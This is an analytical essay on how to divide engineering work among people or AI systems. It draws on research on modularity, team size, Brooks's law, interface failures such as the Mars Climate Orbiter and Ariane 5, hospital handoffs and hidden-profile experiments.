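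Faults in finished products also provide evidence. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili studied Windows Vista, an operating system with more than 50 million lines of code and several thousand developers. They used eight measures of the organisation behind each component, including how many engineers had edited it, how many of those had since left the company, and the rank of the lowest manager whose staff had made more than three quarters of the edits. Together, these identified failure-prone components better than traditional measures such as code complexity or the number of bugs found before release.

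That doesn't prove that scattered responsibility causes faults, since difficult components probably attract more engineers. One of the eight measures, the number of edits, hardly describes the organisation. Still, checking how many people have worked on each part would help a manager decide where to look for trouble.

It is harder to say whether organisations *should* mirror their products. In the studies of firms' performance that Colfer and Baldwin reviewed, mirrored organisations did well in 21 cases and badly in six, while unmirrored ones did well in 13 and badly in ten. These results favour mirroring only slightly, and they may be skewed because researchers prefer to study successful firms.

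### When the boundaries go out of date

Dividing work to suit one design can make it hard to recognize the next. The classic evidence is Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark's 1990 study of photolithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns onto chips. MacCormack and colleagues recount that market leadership changed with each new generation of equipment because the leading firms failed to respond to *architectural innovation*, a change in how components fit together. The firms' knowledge of the old arrangement lay in their routines and in who talked to whom, and Colfer and Baldwin add that the firms had trouble even perceiving the advantages of a new one.

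Suppose laser transmission becomes a practical way for the satellite to send its pictures. The transmitter now needs lenses and a steady mount, so its design depends on the optics and structural engineers, who are on the other team. Three dependencies now cross the boundary between the teams instead of one. The radio engineer may not think of lasers, and the optics engineer may regard transmission as somebody else's job.

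The opposite mistake is to split the work before anyone understands the dependencies. Colfer and Baldwin found ten studies in which this premature modularisation led to poor performance. Chrysler, for example, gave a supplier written interface specifications for the windscreen wipers of the Jeep Cherokee. The supplier misunderstood some of them, the design failed, and the two companies had to start again, this time with daily phone calls and regular meetings. Ford tried to hand the design of whole sections of its cars to suppliers and failed, while Hyundai went more slowly and seemed to be succeeding.

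Both mistakes come from a lack of knowledge. To avoid them in fast-changing industries, Colfer and Baldwin recommend *partial mirroring*, in which a firm divides the work but keeps knowledge well beyond its own share. All 20 cases they found did well, though the absence of failures is probably due in part to how researchers choose firms. *Toward a Contingent Model of Mirroring Between Product and Organization* similarly concludes that standard interfaces are not enough unless developers also have access to knowledge of how the components interact.

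This makes a system with broad knowledge valuable, though it may not mean the system should do all the work itself. Someone who understands all six of the satellite's fields can see that the laser belongs with the lenses, and can redivide the work among a team of specialists accordingly.

### Whether a broader mind would need modules

A more ambitious idea is that a single broad mind could do without most of the boundaries between modules. If people build modules because they can't keep a whole design in their heads, a system that could do so might produce better, more tightly integrated designs.

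Conway's argument supports part of this. When one designer handles every subsystem, the organisation's diagram is a single point, which is compatible with any design. Colfer and Baldwin also explain mirroring as a way to save scarce mental resources, and say that simple systems don't need it because people can easily understand them. A system that is complex for a team of people might be simple in this sense for a more capable mind.

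Integrated designs sometimes beat modular ones. When Shimano introduced a superior integrated set of gears and related parts for bicycles, demand for the modular alternatives disappeared and the specialist firms left the market. *Toward a Contingent Model of Mirroring Between Product and Organization* advises managers to keep a more integrated organisation if their customers demand especially high performance or reliability, even when the product is modular. In the satellite, a single designer might make the frame serve as both radiator and lens mount, choosing materials that keep the lenses in focus as everything warms up. That could save weight, but three specialists protecting their own margins would be unlikely to propose it.

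The evidence that integrated designs are generally better is much weaker. In all seven industry studies that Colfer and Baldwin classed as descriptive, the new architecture was more modular than the old one, and the industry then split into specialist firms. Only two of the other three industry studies describe a move towards integration. People did the work in these industries, so modular designs may have won partly because they let many firms work in parallel. But tight integration can also happen by accident. Colfer and Baldwin note that supposedly separate modules inside a firm very commonly merge into one large interconnected system, because people who can talk easily have little reason to respect the boundaries. A single AI designer might also let modules merge without improving the design.

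Modules also have advantages that don't depend on the designer's limits. Hora succeeded because he had stable intermediate results, not because of communication, since he and Tempus each worked alone. Such results are useful to anyone whose work might be interrupted by a crash, a failed test or a customer's new request.

Testing also takes fewer attempts when each part can be checked separately. Simon describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone guessing blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average, but only 500 if each dial clicks at its correct setting. Ten candidate designs for each of the satellite's six parts make a million combinations. Testing the parts separately takes only sixty tests, provided that each part can pass or fail by itself. A fast enough AI might simulate all million combinations, but it could not build a million satellites and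 test them in a vacuum chamber.

Modules also make repair and replacement easier and product variety cheaper, however much any one designer can remember. If the supplier stops making the satellite's amplifier, a designer with a modular radio can replace just the radio. If the frame also serves as the radiator and lens mount, a hotter replacement amplifier may require a new frame and more focus tests. Black and Decker designed a wide range of power tools around standard components, and Sony used a similar approach to offer many versions of the Walkman at low cost.

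The number of parts a designer can integrate also grows more slowly than the designer's memory. If every part of a design affects every other part, *n* parts have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 dependencies, so six parts have fifteen. A designer who could track a hundred times as many, or 1,500, could manage only about 55 fully connected parts. An AI agent's context window imposes a similar limit. Information hiding lets the agent work on one module while seeing only the interfaces of the others.

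A broader mind would therefore probably use larger modules and put the boundaries in different places, but it would still want modules. Software designers can avoid some of the trade-off between modularity and efficiency. Parnas worried that constant requests between modules would slow a program down, and proposed tools that would merge the modules when assembling the final version. Programmers would change the separate modules, and the computer would run the merged program. The satellite's designer can't do this, because a frame that doubles as a radiator is a single piece of metal both during repairs and in orbit.

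## Setting the size of the team

After dividing the work, a project manager has to decide how many people to put on it. Planners often count in person-months, the work that one person does in a month. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) argues that this unit is a good measure of cost but a poor measure of progress. Twelve people cost as much in one month as one person does in twelve, but they rarely get as much done. People and months are interchangeable in picking cotton, because the pickers don't have to talk to each other. Adding people doesn't shorten a process that can't be divided, such as a nine-month pregnancy. Brooks's main evidence was his own experience at IBM managing the development of OS/360, an operating system that came out late and cost several times the estimate.

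### Adding people to a late project

Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Newcomers have to learn the technology, the goals and the plan from people who would otherwise be doing the work. The manager also has to divide the remaining work again, which wastes some of what people have already done and lengthens testing. And each newcomer is one more person for everyone else to keep informed.

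In Brooks's example, three people have four months to do 12 person-months of work. The first quarter of the job takes them two months instead of one. That leaves 9 person-months of work, and the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, while the other two continue the work. At the end of that month, five trained people have one month left to do at least 7 person-months of work. Brooks expects the true figure to be substantially higher, because dividing the job again wastes some finished work and lengthens testing.

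Brooks concludes that the project is now as late as if the manager had added nobody. That depends on how much work the new division adds. If it added none, five people could do the 7 person-months in 1.4 months and finish after 4.4 months, while the original three would have needed 5 months. The newcomers make the project later only if the added work exceeds 3 person-months, a quarter of the original job. That could easily happen in a tangled program but is less likely in a modular one. Brooks himself calls the law an outrageous oversimplification.

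### A model of the best size

A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so six people make 15 pairs and twelve make 66. To see how this limits the size of a team, suppose that a job contains *W* person-days of work, which people can share equally, and that keeping each pair coordinated adds *c* days to the schedule. Then

time = *W*/*n* + *c* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

For a job of 120 person-days, the model gives these times:

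| People | Pairs | Days if *c* = 0.5 | Days if *c* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 3 | 41.5 | 40.75 |
| 6 | 15 | **27.5** | 23.75 |
| 8 | 28 | 29 | **22** |
| 12 | 66 | 43 | 26.5 |

When coordination between each pair of people takes half a day, a team of six finishes fastest, and a team of twelve takes longer than a team of three. Halving that time raises the best size to eight, so quicker communication favours larger teams rather than a single worker. One person would be fastest only if coordinating with a second person took more than 60 days.

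Faster work favours smaller teams. If everyone worked ten times as fast but coordination still took half a day per pair, the best team would have three people and take 5.5 days, compared with 12 days for one person. If coordination also became ten times faster, the best size would go back to six. The best group size for fast AI agents therefore depends partly on how quickly they coordinate compared with how quickly they work, which has to be measured.

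A small team can also be too slow for a large project, however good its members are. Brooks estimates that OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years. He imagines replacing the whole staff with ten excellent programmers, each seven times as productive as a mediocre one, and generously assumes that needing less communication makes them another seven times as productive. They would still need ten years, and one such programmer, on the same assumptions, would need a century.

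Dividing a team into groups can reduce the number of pairs. Twelve people in three groups of four, linked only through the groups' leads, make 21 pairs instead of 66. At half a day per pair, they would finish in 20.5 days, faster than any team in the table. This assumes that people in different groups never need to talk directly. Brooks warns that such a tree suits authority better than communication, which is why companies add committees and task forces that cut across it. But some pairs have no reason to talk. In the satellite, only seven of the fifteen pairs have a dependency.

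The model's exact numbers shouldn't be taken seriously, because it adds every pair's half-day to the schedule, as if only one pair could talk at a time. If separate pairs could talk at the same time, the best team size would nearly triple to sixteen. That team could get through all its conversations in 7.5 days and finish the job in 15.

### Tests on open-source software

Open-source projects keep public records of who changed the code and when, so researchers have used these records to test whether larger teams get less done per person. In *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) divided the history of 164 projects into five-day windows and counted the active developers and commits (batches of changes to the shared code) in each. On average, output grew as the number of developers to the power 4/3, so doubling the team multiplied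 output by about 2.5.

Sornette and colleagues suggest this may happen because one person's commit prompts others, for example when somebody notices a bug and fixes it. But they also point out that a few people do most of the work in open source, and that a larger group is more likely to include one of them. If that is the main reason, developers aren't necessarily making each other more productive, and a manager who adds average programmers shouldn't expect the same gain.

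In 2016, Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer reported the opposite from a study of 58 projects. They measured output by the number of characters changed and found no project in which output grew faster than the team. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) links the fall in output per person to how much denser the network of developers editing the same code became as teams grew.

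One difference is the size of the projects chosen. In *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Maillart and Sornette (2016) point out that Scholtes and his co-authors chose only projects with more than 50 developers, while 134 of the 164 projects in the earlier study had fewer. They conclude that their own result holds for up to 30 to 50 people working at the same time, and that the opposite may hold for larger projects.

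That explanation accounts for only a small part of the disagreement. In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) applied each group's method to the other's projects. Using Sornette's method, they found that output grew faster than team size in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects. Using Scholtes's method, they found that it grew more slowly than team size in 130 of the 159 Sornette projects they could trace.

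Gut and Goldman found a bias in each method:

- Sornette and colleagues averaged only the periods with a statistically significant relation between team size and output. This tends to drop the periods when extra people made little difference, and so exaggerates the benefit of a larger team.
- Scholtes and colleagues included each project's first days online, when developers often upload code that they wrote earlier. These uploads make small early teams look extremely productive.

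After Gut and Goldman corrected for both, Sornette's method still found faster-than-proportional growth in about 85% of all the projects, and Scholtes's method found it in about 37%. Because the two methods differ so much on the same projects, neither original result is a safe basis for planning.

The best evidence is probably *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022), though it comes from some of the same researchers as the 2016 study. They sampled 201 projects across the full range of team sizes, removed unusually large and small commits, and compared eight measures of output. Doubling the team size was associated with a 22–30% fall in output per person if the pattern of who edited whose code stayed the same. Their estimates imply a fall of roughly 13–21% if that pattern was allowed to change. Adding people usually does change it, so the smaller figures may be more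 useful to a manager.

A team twice the size with 30% lower output per person still produces 40% more in total. So the results support the claim that larger teams are less efficient, but not that they are slower. Team size also explained less than 15% of the variation in output per person, and some small teams produced thousands of times as much per person as others. Who is on the team and what they work on probably matter much more than its size.

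None of these studies tests Brooks's law as he stated it, because they don't follow managers who add people to late projects. Open-source contributors often choose when to join, and they may join because a project is already busy. Changed characters and commits are also poor measures of useful work, because a developer who spends a week finding a one-line security fix would register almost no output.

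### Data from industry

Company records avoid the problem of volunteers choosing when to join, but the results are still unclear. Gut and Goldman describe an analysis of a large international database of industry projects, which measures output by the functions that the software provides. The analysis excluded more than half of the records because of poor quality and found no statistically reliable advantage or disadvantage of scale in most of the remaining categories. Larger projects were more efficient when written in the programming languages Java and Visual Basic, but less efficient in PL/I, an older language. Two literature reviews, of 121 and 99 publications, found that larger teams were slightly or moderately less productive.

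Older figures from Brooks show much larger differences. At IBM, Joel Aron compared nine large systems, each with more than 25 programmers. Productivity was about 10,000 instructions per person-year where programmers and parts of the system interacted very little, 5,000 where they interacted somewhat, and 1,500 where they interacted a lot. At Bell Telephone Laboratories, teams of 83 and 60 programmers each wrote a control program at about 600 words of program per person-year, while teams of 9 and 13 each wrote a translation program at about 2,200.

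The control programs were also more complicated, so coordination may not explain the whole difference. Brooks says he can't tell whether they needed more people because they were harder, or took more work because more people were on them.

Large programs are disproportionately hard even for someone working alone. Brooks cites a study in which a single programmer needed an average of 178 hours for a program of about 3,200 words, but less than a quarter of that time for a program half as long. Some of the extra time that seems to go to coordination in a large project may therefore come from the difficulty of the project itself, which a single AI system would also face.

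### General knowledge and specialisation

Productivity figures are calculated as if team members were interchangeable, but people also form teams so that each member can specialise. Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limited specialisation. A village, for example, can't support a heart surgeon. Becker and Murphy argue that in modern economies the cost of combining specialists usually limits specialisation more. Most paediatricians don't specialise in a single childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several specialists to find out. Specialists do exist for liver disease and cancer, where the extra expertise is worth the trouble.

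In Becker and Murphy's model, an increase in general knowledge makes the best team larger, because they assume that general knowledge makes it more rewarding to learn a particular task well. For example, a surgeon gains more from concentrating on one organ when there is a lot of medical knowledge about it. They estimate that at most 15% of doctors were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with more than 75% of American doctors in recent decades.

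These effects can be strong. Suppose the benefit per member rises with the square root of the team's size, and the coordination cost per member rises in proportion to size. Halving the coordination cost or doubling the benefit would then make the best team four times as large. An AI that helps people learn and communicate could therefore lead to larger teams of narrower specialists, unless it already has every specialist's skill.

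### Passing difficult problems upward

The paediatrician example assumes that the right expert is hard to find. In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano proposed a model of how organisations deal with this. In this model, as Ide and Talamàs (2023) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, less knowledgeable people take on problems as they arrive and pass the ones they can't solve to someone who knows more. Experts then spend their time on rare problems. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, wrote in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

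Suppose each worker meets ten problems a day, solves eight, and takes the other two to an expert, who needs 15 minutes to answer each one. In an eight-hour day the expert can answer 32 questions, enough to support 16 workers. If each answer took half as long, the same expert could support 32 workers, so faster communication again makes the group larger. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* that early empirical work has supported many of the theory's main implications, though both helped develop the theory.

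Ide and Talamàs add AI agents to this hierarchy. All the agents have the same fixed level of knowledge, and computing power is plentiful compared with human time. What happens next depends on how much the agents know and whether they can work by themselves:

- **Independent agents with workers' knowledge:** The best experts switch to supporting the agents, and some workers move up to fill the gap. The remaining workers have to rely on less knowledgeable people for help and also compete with the agents, so the least knowledgeable people lose and the most knowledgeable gain.
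- **Independent agents with experts' knowledge:** The least knowledgeable people take their questions to an agent, and the weakest experts return to routine work. People at both ends of the scale gain, because the top experts can use agents for routine work.
- **Agents that can only give advice:** The least knowledgeable people benefit most, since the agents help them without competing for their work. Total output is lower than with independent agents.

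The evidence for these changes is still thin. Ide and Talamàs offer what they call anecdotal support, including a study of investment banks in which AI took over work that junior analysts used to do, leaving the analysts more distant from senior partners.

The model also puts all knowledge on a single scale, so that an expert can solve every problem a worker can. This assumption fits a help desk better than the satellite, where the heat engineer and the optics engineer each know things the other doesn't. The model can help a manager decide whether an AI should handle routine questions or hard ones, but not whether one AI should replace specialists in several fields.

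## Controlling interfaces and handoffs

However well a manager divides the work, some groups will still depend on each other and hand over unfinished work. The aircraft-engine study found that people are more likely to neglect interfaces that cross an organisational boundary. Official investigations of engineering failures describe in detail how interfaces go wrong, so we can ask whether one person who understood all the fields would have prevented each failure.

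### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite for Mars, on 23 September 1999. Lockheed Martin operated the spacecraft from Denver, while navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) calculated its path. Small thruster firings kept the onboard flywheels within their working range but also pushed the craft slightly, so the navigators needed a file recording the strength of each firing. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface specification required newton-seconds, and the navigators assumed the file used that unit. Lockheed Martin's software wrote pound-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45.

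The firings also came 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The craft's solar panel was lopsided, so sunlight slowly turned the craft. Engineers had planned to flip the craft every day to cancel this effect, but they dropped the plan and didn't tell the navigators.

The navigators had plenty of chances to find the error. Format errors made the files unusable for four months, but within a week of getting readable ones in April, the navigators could see that something was wrong. They couldn't measure most of the thrust directly because it was at right angles to the line of sight from Earth. The spacecraft also calculated its own velocity changes, in the right units, and sent them to Earth, but the navigators didn't know that until long after launch. They relied on email to sort out the discrepancies and didn't use the formal system for reporting problems.

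The craft was supposed to pass 226 km above Mars. During the last week the estimate fell to 150–170 km, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. The lowest survivable height was about 80 km, and the craft's actual height was probably 57 km. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre but had never prepared one. Four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and the cause was clear two days later.

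Those two days are the best argument for a single mind. Together, the two groups knew enough to solve the problem quickly, and they could have done so in April. Someone who understood and was following both the flywheels and the navigation would probably have found the error months earlier. But breadth wouldn't have prevented the original slip, since engineers in both groups presumably knew the difference between a pound and a newton. Attention was also scarce. The same operations project was running three missions, with one navigator assigned to this craft, and NASA (2000) adds that the programme had accepted significant cuts in money and staff. Because of the error, NASA lost the mission and the radio relay that its next Mars lander was supposed to use.

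### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence in June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Its software was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4. The function that aligns the unit before launch kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that Ariane 4 crews could restart the countdown quickly after a late pause. Crews had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

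Ariane 5 builds up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. A number related to that speed exceeded 32,767, the most its 16-bit slot could hold. The unit treated this as a hardware fault and shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

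The engineers had considered this kind of error and found seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, believing those values were physically limited or had a wide margin. The project partners made that decision jointly. They also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the supplier built and tested the unit to that specification.

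The error caused the loss of the rocket and its payload. The supplier could have caught it by feeding the unit a simulated Ariane 5 flight on the ground. The team running full flight simulations could also have caught it, but in 1992 the project decided to use software models instead of the real units.

A designer with both the code and the trajectory in mind would only have had to compare two numbers. However, the partners who had this information between them took part in the same reviews, and none of them made the comparison. A broad mind would also have to think of making it, and years of success on Ariane 4 were a good reason not to bother. Breadth would have improved the odds here, but I wouldn't

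 count on it.

### Airbus A380

The Airbus A380, a double-decker airliner, has about 530 km of wiring, with 100,000 wires and 40,300 connectors. Engineers in Hamburg designed wiring for their sections of the fuselage, and workers in Toulouse joined the sections together. Some wires were too short to reach the next section, and others were too thick to bend where the design required.

Press accounts usually blame incompatible software. The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* (2006) reports that the German engineers kept using Catia 4, an older version of the design program Airbus wanted everyone to use, and entered their work into the shared model in ways that distorted it. A French Senate report, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires économiques* (Le Grand, 2006), puts more weight on training. Flight tests kept producing design changes, and the Hamburg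 teams couldn't use the three-dimensional model fast enough to keep up. The French teams had learned to use it on an earlier aircraft. According to domain-b's *Airbus confirms further A380 delay and launches company restructuring plan* (2006), Airbus similarly said that it had introduced the model late and that people were still learning it. Both explanations may be true, but a common file format would have solved only the software problem.

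The Toulouse teams expected wiring that fitted the current aircraft, but the wiring from Hamburg didn't fit. Noël Forgeard, who had run Airbus, told the French Senate that the Hamburg teams had failed to check their drawings against the overall design, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Le Grand argues that the failure to plan for training was a management error that went well beyond Hamburg.

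Airbus had planned to deliver 141 A380s by the end of 2010. By October 2006, it had lowered that forecast to 84. Figures presented to the French National Assembly put the cost for 2006–2010 at €4.8 billion in operating results and €6.3 billion in cash.

A single designer would have helped more here than in the other three failures, because one person working in one up-to-date model has no second set of drawings to reconcile. But the delay also grew because people were slow to admit the problem, and knowing more fields doesn't make anyone more willing to report bad news. The Seattle Times reports that the wiring trouble appeared soon after production began in mid-2004, and that Airbus played it down for two years. A French union leader accused the Germans of hiding it to save jobs.

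### Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines differed in size and position from those of earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software called MCAS to keep the handling consistent, according to the *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. MCAS could push the nose down without any action by the pilot. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020), it did so in both fatal crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, because of the failure of a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

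Boeing assumed that pilots who didn't know about MCAS could cope if it malfunctioned. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this kind of faulty assumption alongside concealment, Boeing's influence over its regulator, and production pressure as Boeing tried to compete with Airbus's new A320neo.

The FAA was in a position to notice, but an international panel found that the agency knew too little about what MCAS did and that Boeing staff who did certification work had faced undue pressure (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) adds that Boeing withheld key information from pilots and regulators. AirInsight (2020) reports that the company dismissed or inadequately addressed concerns that some of its own people raised about MCAS. The crashes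 killed 346 people, led to the grounding of the aircraft and cost billions of dollars, according to Levin's *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (2020).

Of the four cases, this one gives the weakest support for breadth. An engineer who understood aerodynamics, software and pilots' reactions would have had good reason to object to relying on one sensor, but people with relevant knowledge did object to parts of the system, and it went into service anyway.

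### Sorting the causes

| | Missing knowledge | Missing communication | Pressure and incentives | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mars Climate Orbiter** | Navigators knew little about how the craft controlled its orientation | Nobody told them about the cancelled daily flip | Cuts in money and staff | End-to-end test of the ground software |
| **Ariane 5** | Nobody fully understood the limits of the old code | The specification left out the new trajectory | Reluctance to change working software | Flight simulation with the real unit |
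| **A380** | Hamburg was still learning the design tool | Wiring drawings lagged behind design changes | National rivalry and fear for jobs | Regular comparison with the whole design |
| **737 MAX** | The regulator lacked expertise in MCAS | Boeing withheld information | Competition with Airbus | Adequate outside review of MCAS |

Broad knowledge directly addresses only the problems in the first column. A single worker who does the whole job, rather than just understanding it, also avoids many of those in the second. The problems in the other two columns would remain. A single system working to a deadline can skip a test as easily as a team can, and its owner may want it to.

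### How common interface errors are

Four famous disasters can't show how often interfaces cause trouble. In its second report on the orbiter, NASA tallied the themes of eight investigations and studies, mostly of space projects. Reviews, risk management and testing each came up in six of them, communication in five, staffing in three, and systems engineering and training in two each. The collection is small and mixed, and it includes the orbiter itself. The categories also overlap, because reviews are one way groups communicate. Still, weak checking came up at least as often as weak communication.

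Robyn Lutz's 1993 study of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft is more useful because it counted ordinary errors. It covered 387 software errors that engineers found while integrating and testing the systems. Interface errors made up roughly a third of the errors on Voyager and a fifth on Galileo. Most of the others were functional errors, in which the software did the wrong thing or failed to do something it needed to do. Among the errors that could have endangered the spacecraft, the most common sources were misunderstood interfaces and gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed. Most of the interface misunderstandings were between the software developers and other groups, not within a development team.

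These shares probably overstate the importance of interfaces across the whole of development, because programmers would already have fixed many errors inside their own modules before the parts came together. But someone with broad knowledge might also prevent some of the functional errors, since a software engineer who knows the hardware well is more likely to notice a missing requirement. The interface share is therefore not an exact measure of the share of errors that one person working across fields could prevent.

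### Documents and tests

The standard remedy is an *interface control document*, which specifies what crosses a boundary, including formats, units and limits. Both sides agree to it, and neither may change it alone. For the invented satellite, the document would replace "five-watt radio" with something like "15 watts of heat into the frame while transmitting".

Mars Climate Orbiter had such a document, and it specified the correct units. The developers of the ground software didn't follow it, and nobody checked that they had. NASA therefore recommended an audit of all data passing between the two organisations, and asked that the software's users sign off on it. It also recommended more face-to-face contact, including a 15-minute meeting every morning.

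A document also can't cover an assumption that neither side has noticed. The Ariane board wanted engineers to list the implicit assumptions in their code and check them against the equipment's limits, which it thought every supplier of critical equipment should have to declare. If the highest horizontal speed the unit could handle had been written down, the trajectory team could have compared it with their own figures.

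Tests catch some of what documents miss. An *integration test* checks that parts work when connected. Ariane's engineers connected the real measuring unit to the main computer and confirmed that the two could exchange messages, but this didn't show whether the messages would make sense during an Ariane 5 flight. An *end-to-end check* runs the whole chain on realistic input and compares the result with an answer obtained some other way.

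For the orbiter, this check could have been simple. Suppose a firing gives the 629 kg craft a push of 100 newton-seconds. Its speed should change by 100/629, or about 0.16 metres per second. The faulty file would have recorded the push as 22.5, and the navigation software would have calculated a change of 0.036 metres per second. Anyone comparing the two results would have seen the error, even without knowing anything about flywheels.

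End-to-end tests are often expensive or imperfect. Ariane's engineers left out the real units partly because the simulator couldn't produce precise enough signals for them. The board accepted that their arguments were technically valid, but thought a less precise test of the whole system would have been better than a precise test without the critical part. A single designer would need such tests too, because they catch the designer's own mistakes.

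### Handing over patients

Hospitals are a good place to study handoffs, because doctors hand over patients at the end of every shift and researchers can count the harm that results. The I-PASS study, published in 2014, introduced a standard handoff for trainee doctors (residents) at nine children's hospitals. The outgoing doctor covers how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, a list of things to do, and what might go wrong. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points. The programme also included training and feedback.

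Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell by 30%. Harm that doctors couldn't have prevented hardly changed, which suggests that the later patients weren't simply healthier. Handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient. Three of the nine hospitals saw no significant fall in errors. The study compared each hospital with its own past and had no control group, so other improvements may have contributed. If the programme caused the whole change, poor handoffs had been responsible for at least a fifth of the errors, and probably more, since the new handoffs weren't perfect.

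Two large randomised trials changed the number of handoffs instead of their quality. Both compared standard shift limits for residents with flexible rules that allowed longer shifts, and so fewer handoffs, within the same 80-hour weekly limit.

- **FIRST (2016)** covered 117 surgical training programmes and 138,691 patients. Under the flexible rules, 32% of residents reported handing over patients with active problems, compared with 46% under the standard rules. Death or serious complications affected 9.1% of patients under the flexible rules and 9.0% under the standard ones.
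- **iCOMPARE (2019)** covered 63 programmes in internal medicine. Deaths within 30 days went from 12.6% to 12.5% under the flexible rules and from 12.7% to 12.2% under the standard ones. The difference was small enough to meet the trial's test that flexible rules were not meaningfully worse.

Handoffs may still do harm despite these null results. Longer shifts make doctors more tired, and the harm from fatigue may have cancelled out the benefit of continuity. Senior doctors and nurses also stay involved when a resident goes home, and may catch what the handoff missed. The trials mainly rule out a large net benefit from having the same person stay on. A machine that doesn't tire would avoid the harm from fatigue, but the trials can't show how much it would gain, because they never varied handoffs and fatigue separately.

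Mortality is also a much less sensitive measure than the error rate. Most medical errors don't kill anyone, so better handoffs could prevent many of them without visibly changing mortality.

### Ten minutes per programmer

In late 2018, the research organisation Ought tried a far more extreme form of handoff. It recruited 103 volunteer programmers to solve mathematical puzzles in relay. Each programmer had ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. A programmer working alone would have needed an estimated 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

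The volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them in total, and solved four. At the estimated solo speeds, people working alone could have solved 32 to 144 puzzles in that time. That comparison is unfair to the relay, because the volunteers were spread thinly across the puzzles and many chains ended after a few turns. The volunteers also had no practice, and Ought didn't run a proper comparison with people working alone. The experiment suggests that this kind of relay is inefficient for beginners, but it doesn't reliably show how inefficient.

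In the longest chain, 41 people spent nearly seven hours on one puzzle, and a mistake in a single line of code survived to the end because it was hard to find in a ten-minute turn. One participant described opening ten pages of notes that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Reading the problem and the notes sometimes took the whole turn. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a small, self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle. Parnas saw much the same advantage in hiding design decisions inside modules.

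The ten-minute limit also helps explain why the relay went so badly while the hospital trials found so little difference. If a newcomer needs eight minutes to catch up, a ten-minute turn leaves only two minutes for useful work, whereas in an eight-hour shift those eight minutes take up less than 2% of the time. How much a handoff slows the work therefore depends largely on how long the next person needs to catch up compared with how long they can keep working. On a large engineering project, catching up may take weeks. People who return to their own work after a long break also have some catching up to do, as do AI agents that have lost track of a project.

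## Getting a team to use what its members know

Between them, the partners who built Ariane 5 knew how fast the rocket would fly and how large a number its software could hold, but nobody put the two facts together. Handoffs, documents and tests mostly carry information that somebody has already thought to pass on. A team also needs to bring out facts that only one member knows and nobody yet thinks are important. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how well groups do this, mainly with a task called a *hidden profile*. In this task, the members together know enough to make the right choice, but the facts each member has alone would lead them to a wrong one.

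### The hidden profile

Suppose the satellite's radio, heat and optics engineers have to choose between a larger antenna and a stronger amplifier. Seven reasons favor the antenna and four favor the amplifier, all equally good. Everyone knows all four reasons for the amplifier but only one for the antenna. Each engineer also knows two reasons for the antenna that the others don't.

| | Radio engineer | Heat engineer | Optics engineer | All three together |
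|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the antenna that everyone knows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reasons for the antenna that only this engineer knows | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Reasons for the amplifier that everyone knows | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Better choice on these facts** | Amplifier, 4–3 | Amplifier, 4–3 | Amplifier, 4–3 | **Antenna, 7–4** |

If the engineers simply vote, they will all make the wrong choice. The numbers come from an example that Stasser and Titus (1985) use in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* to explain the idea behind their experiment.

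In the experiment, students read about three imaginary candidates for student body president and then met in groups of four to choose one. Candidate A had eight good points, while B and C had four each. When every student read everything, 83% of the 18 groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each student read about only two of A's good points, although the group had all eight between them. Only 18% of those groups chose A, a smaller share than if they had picked at random.

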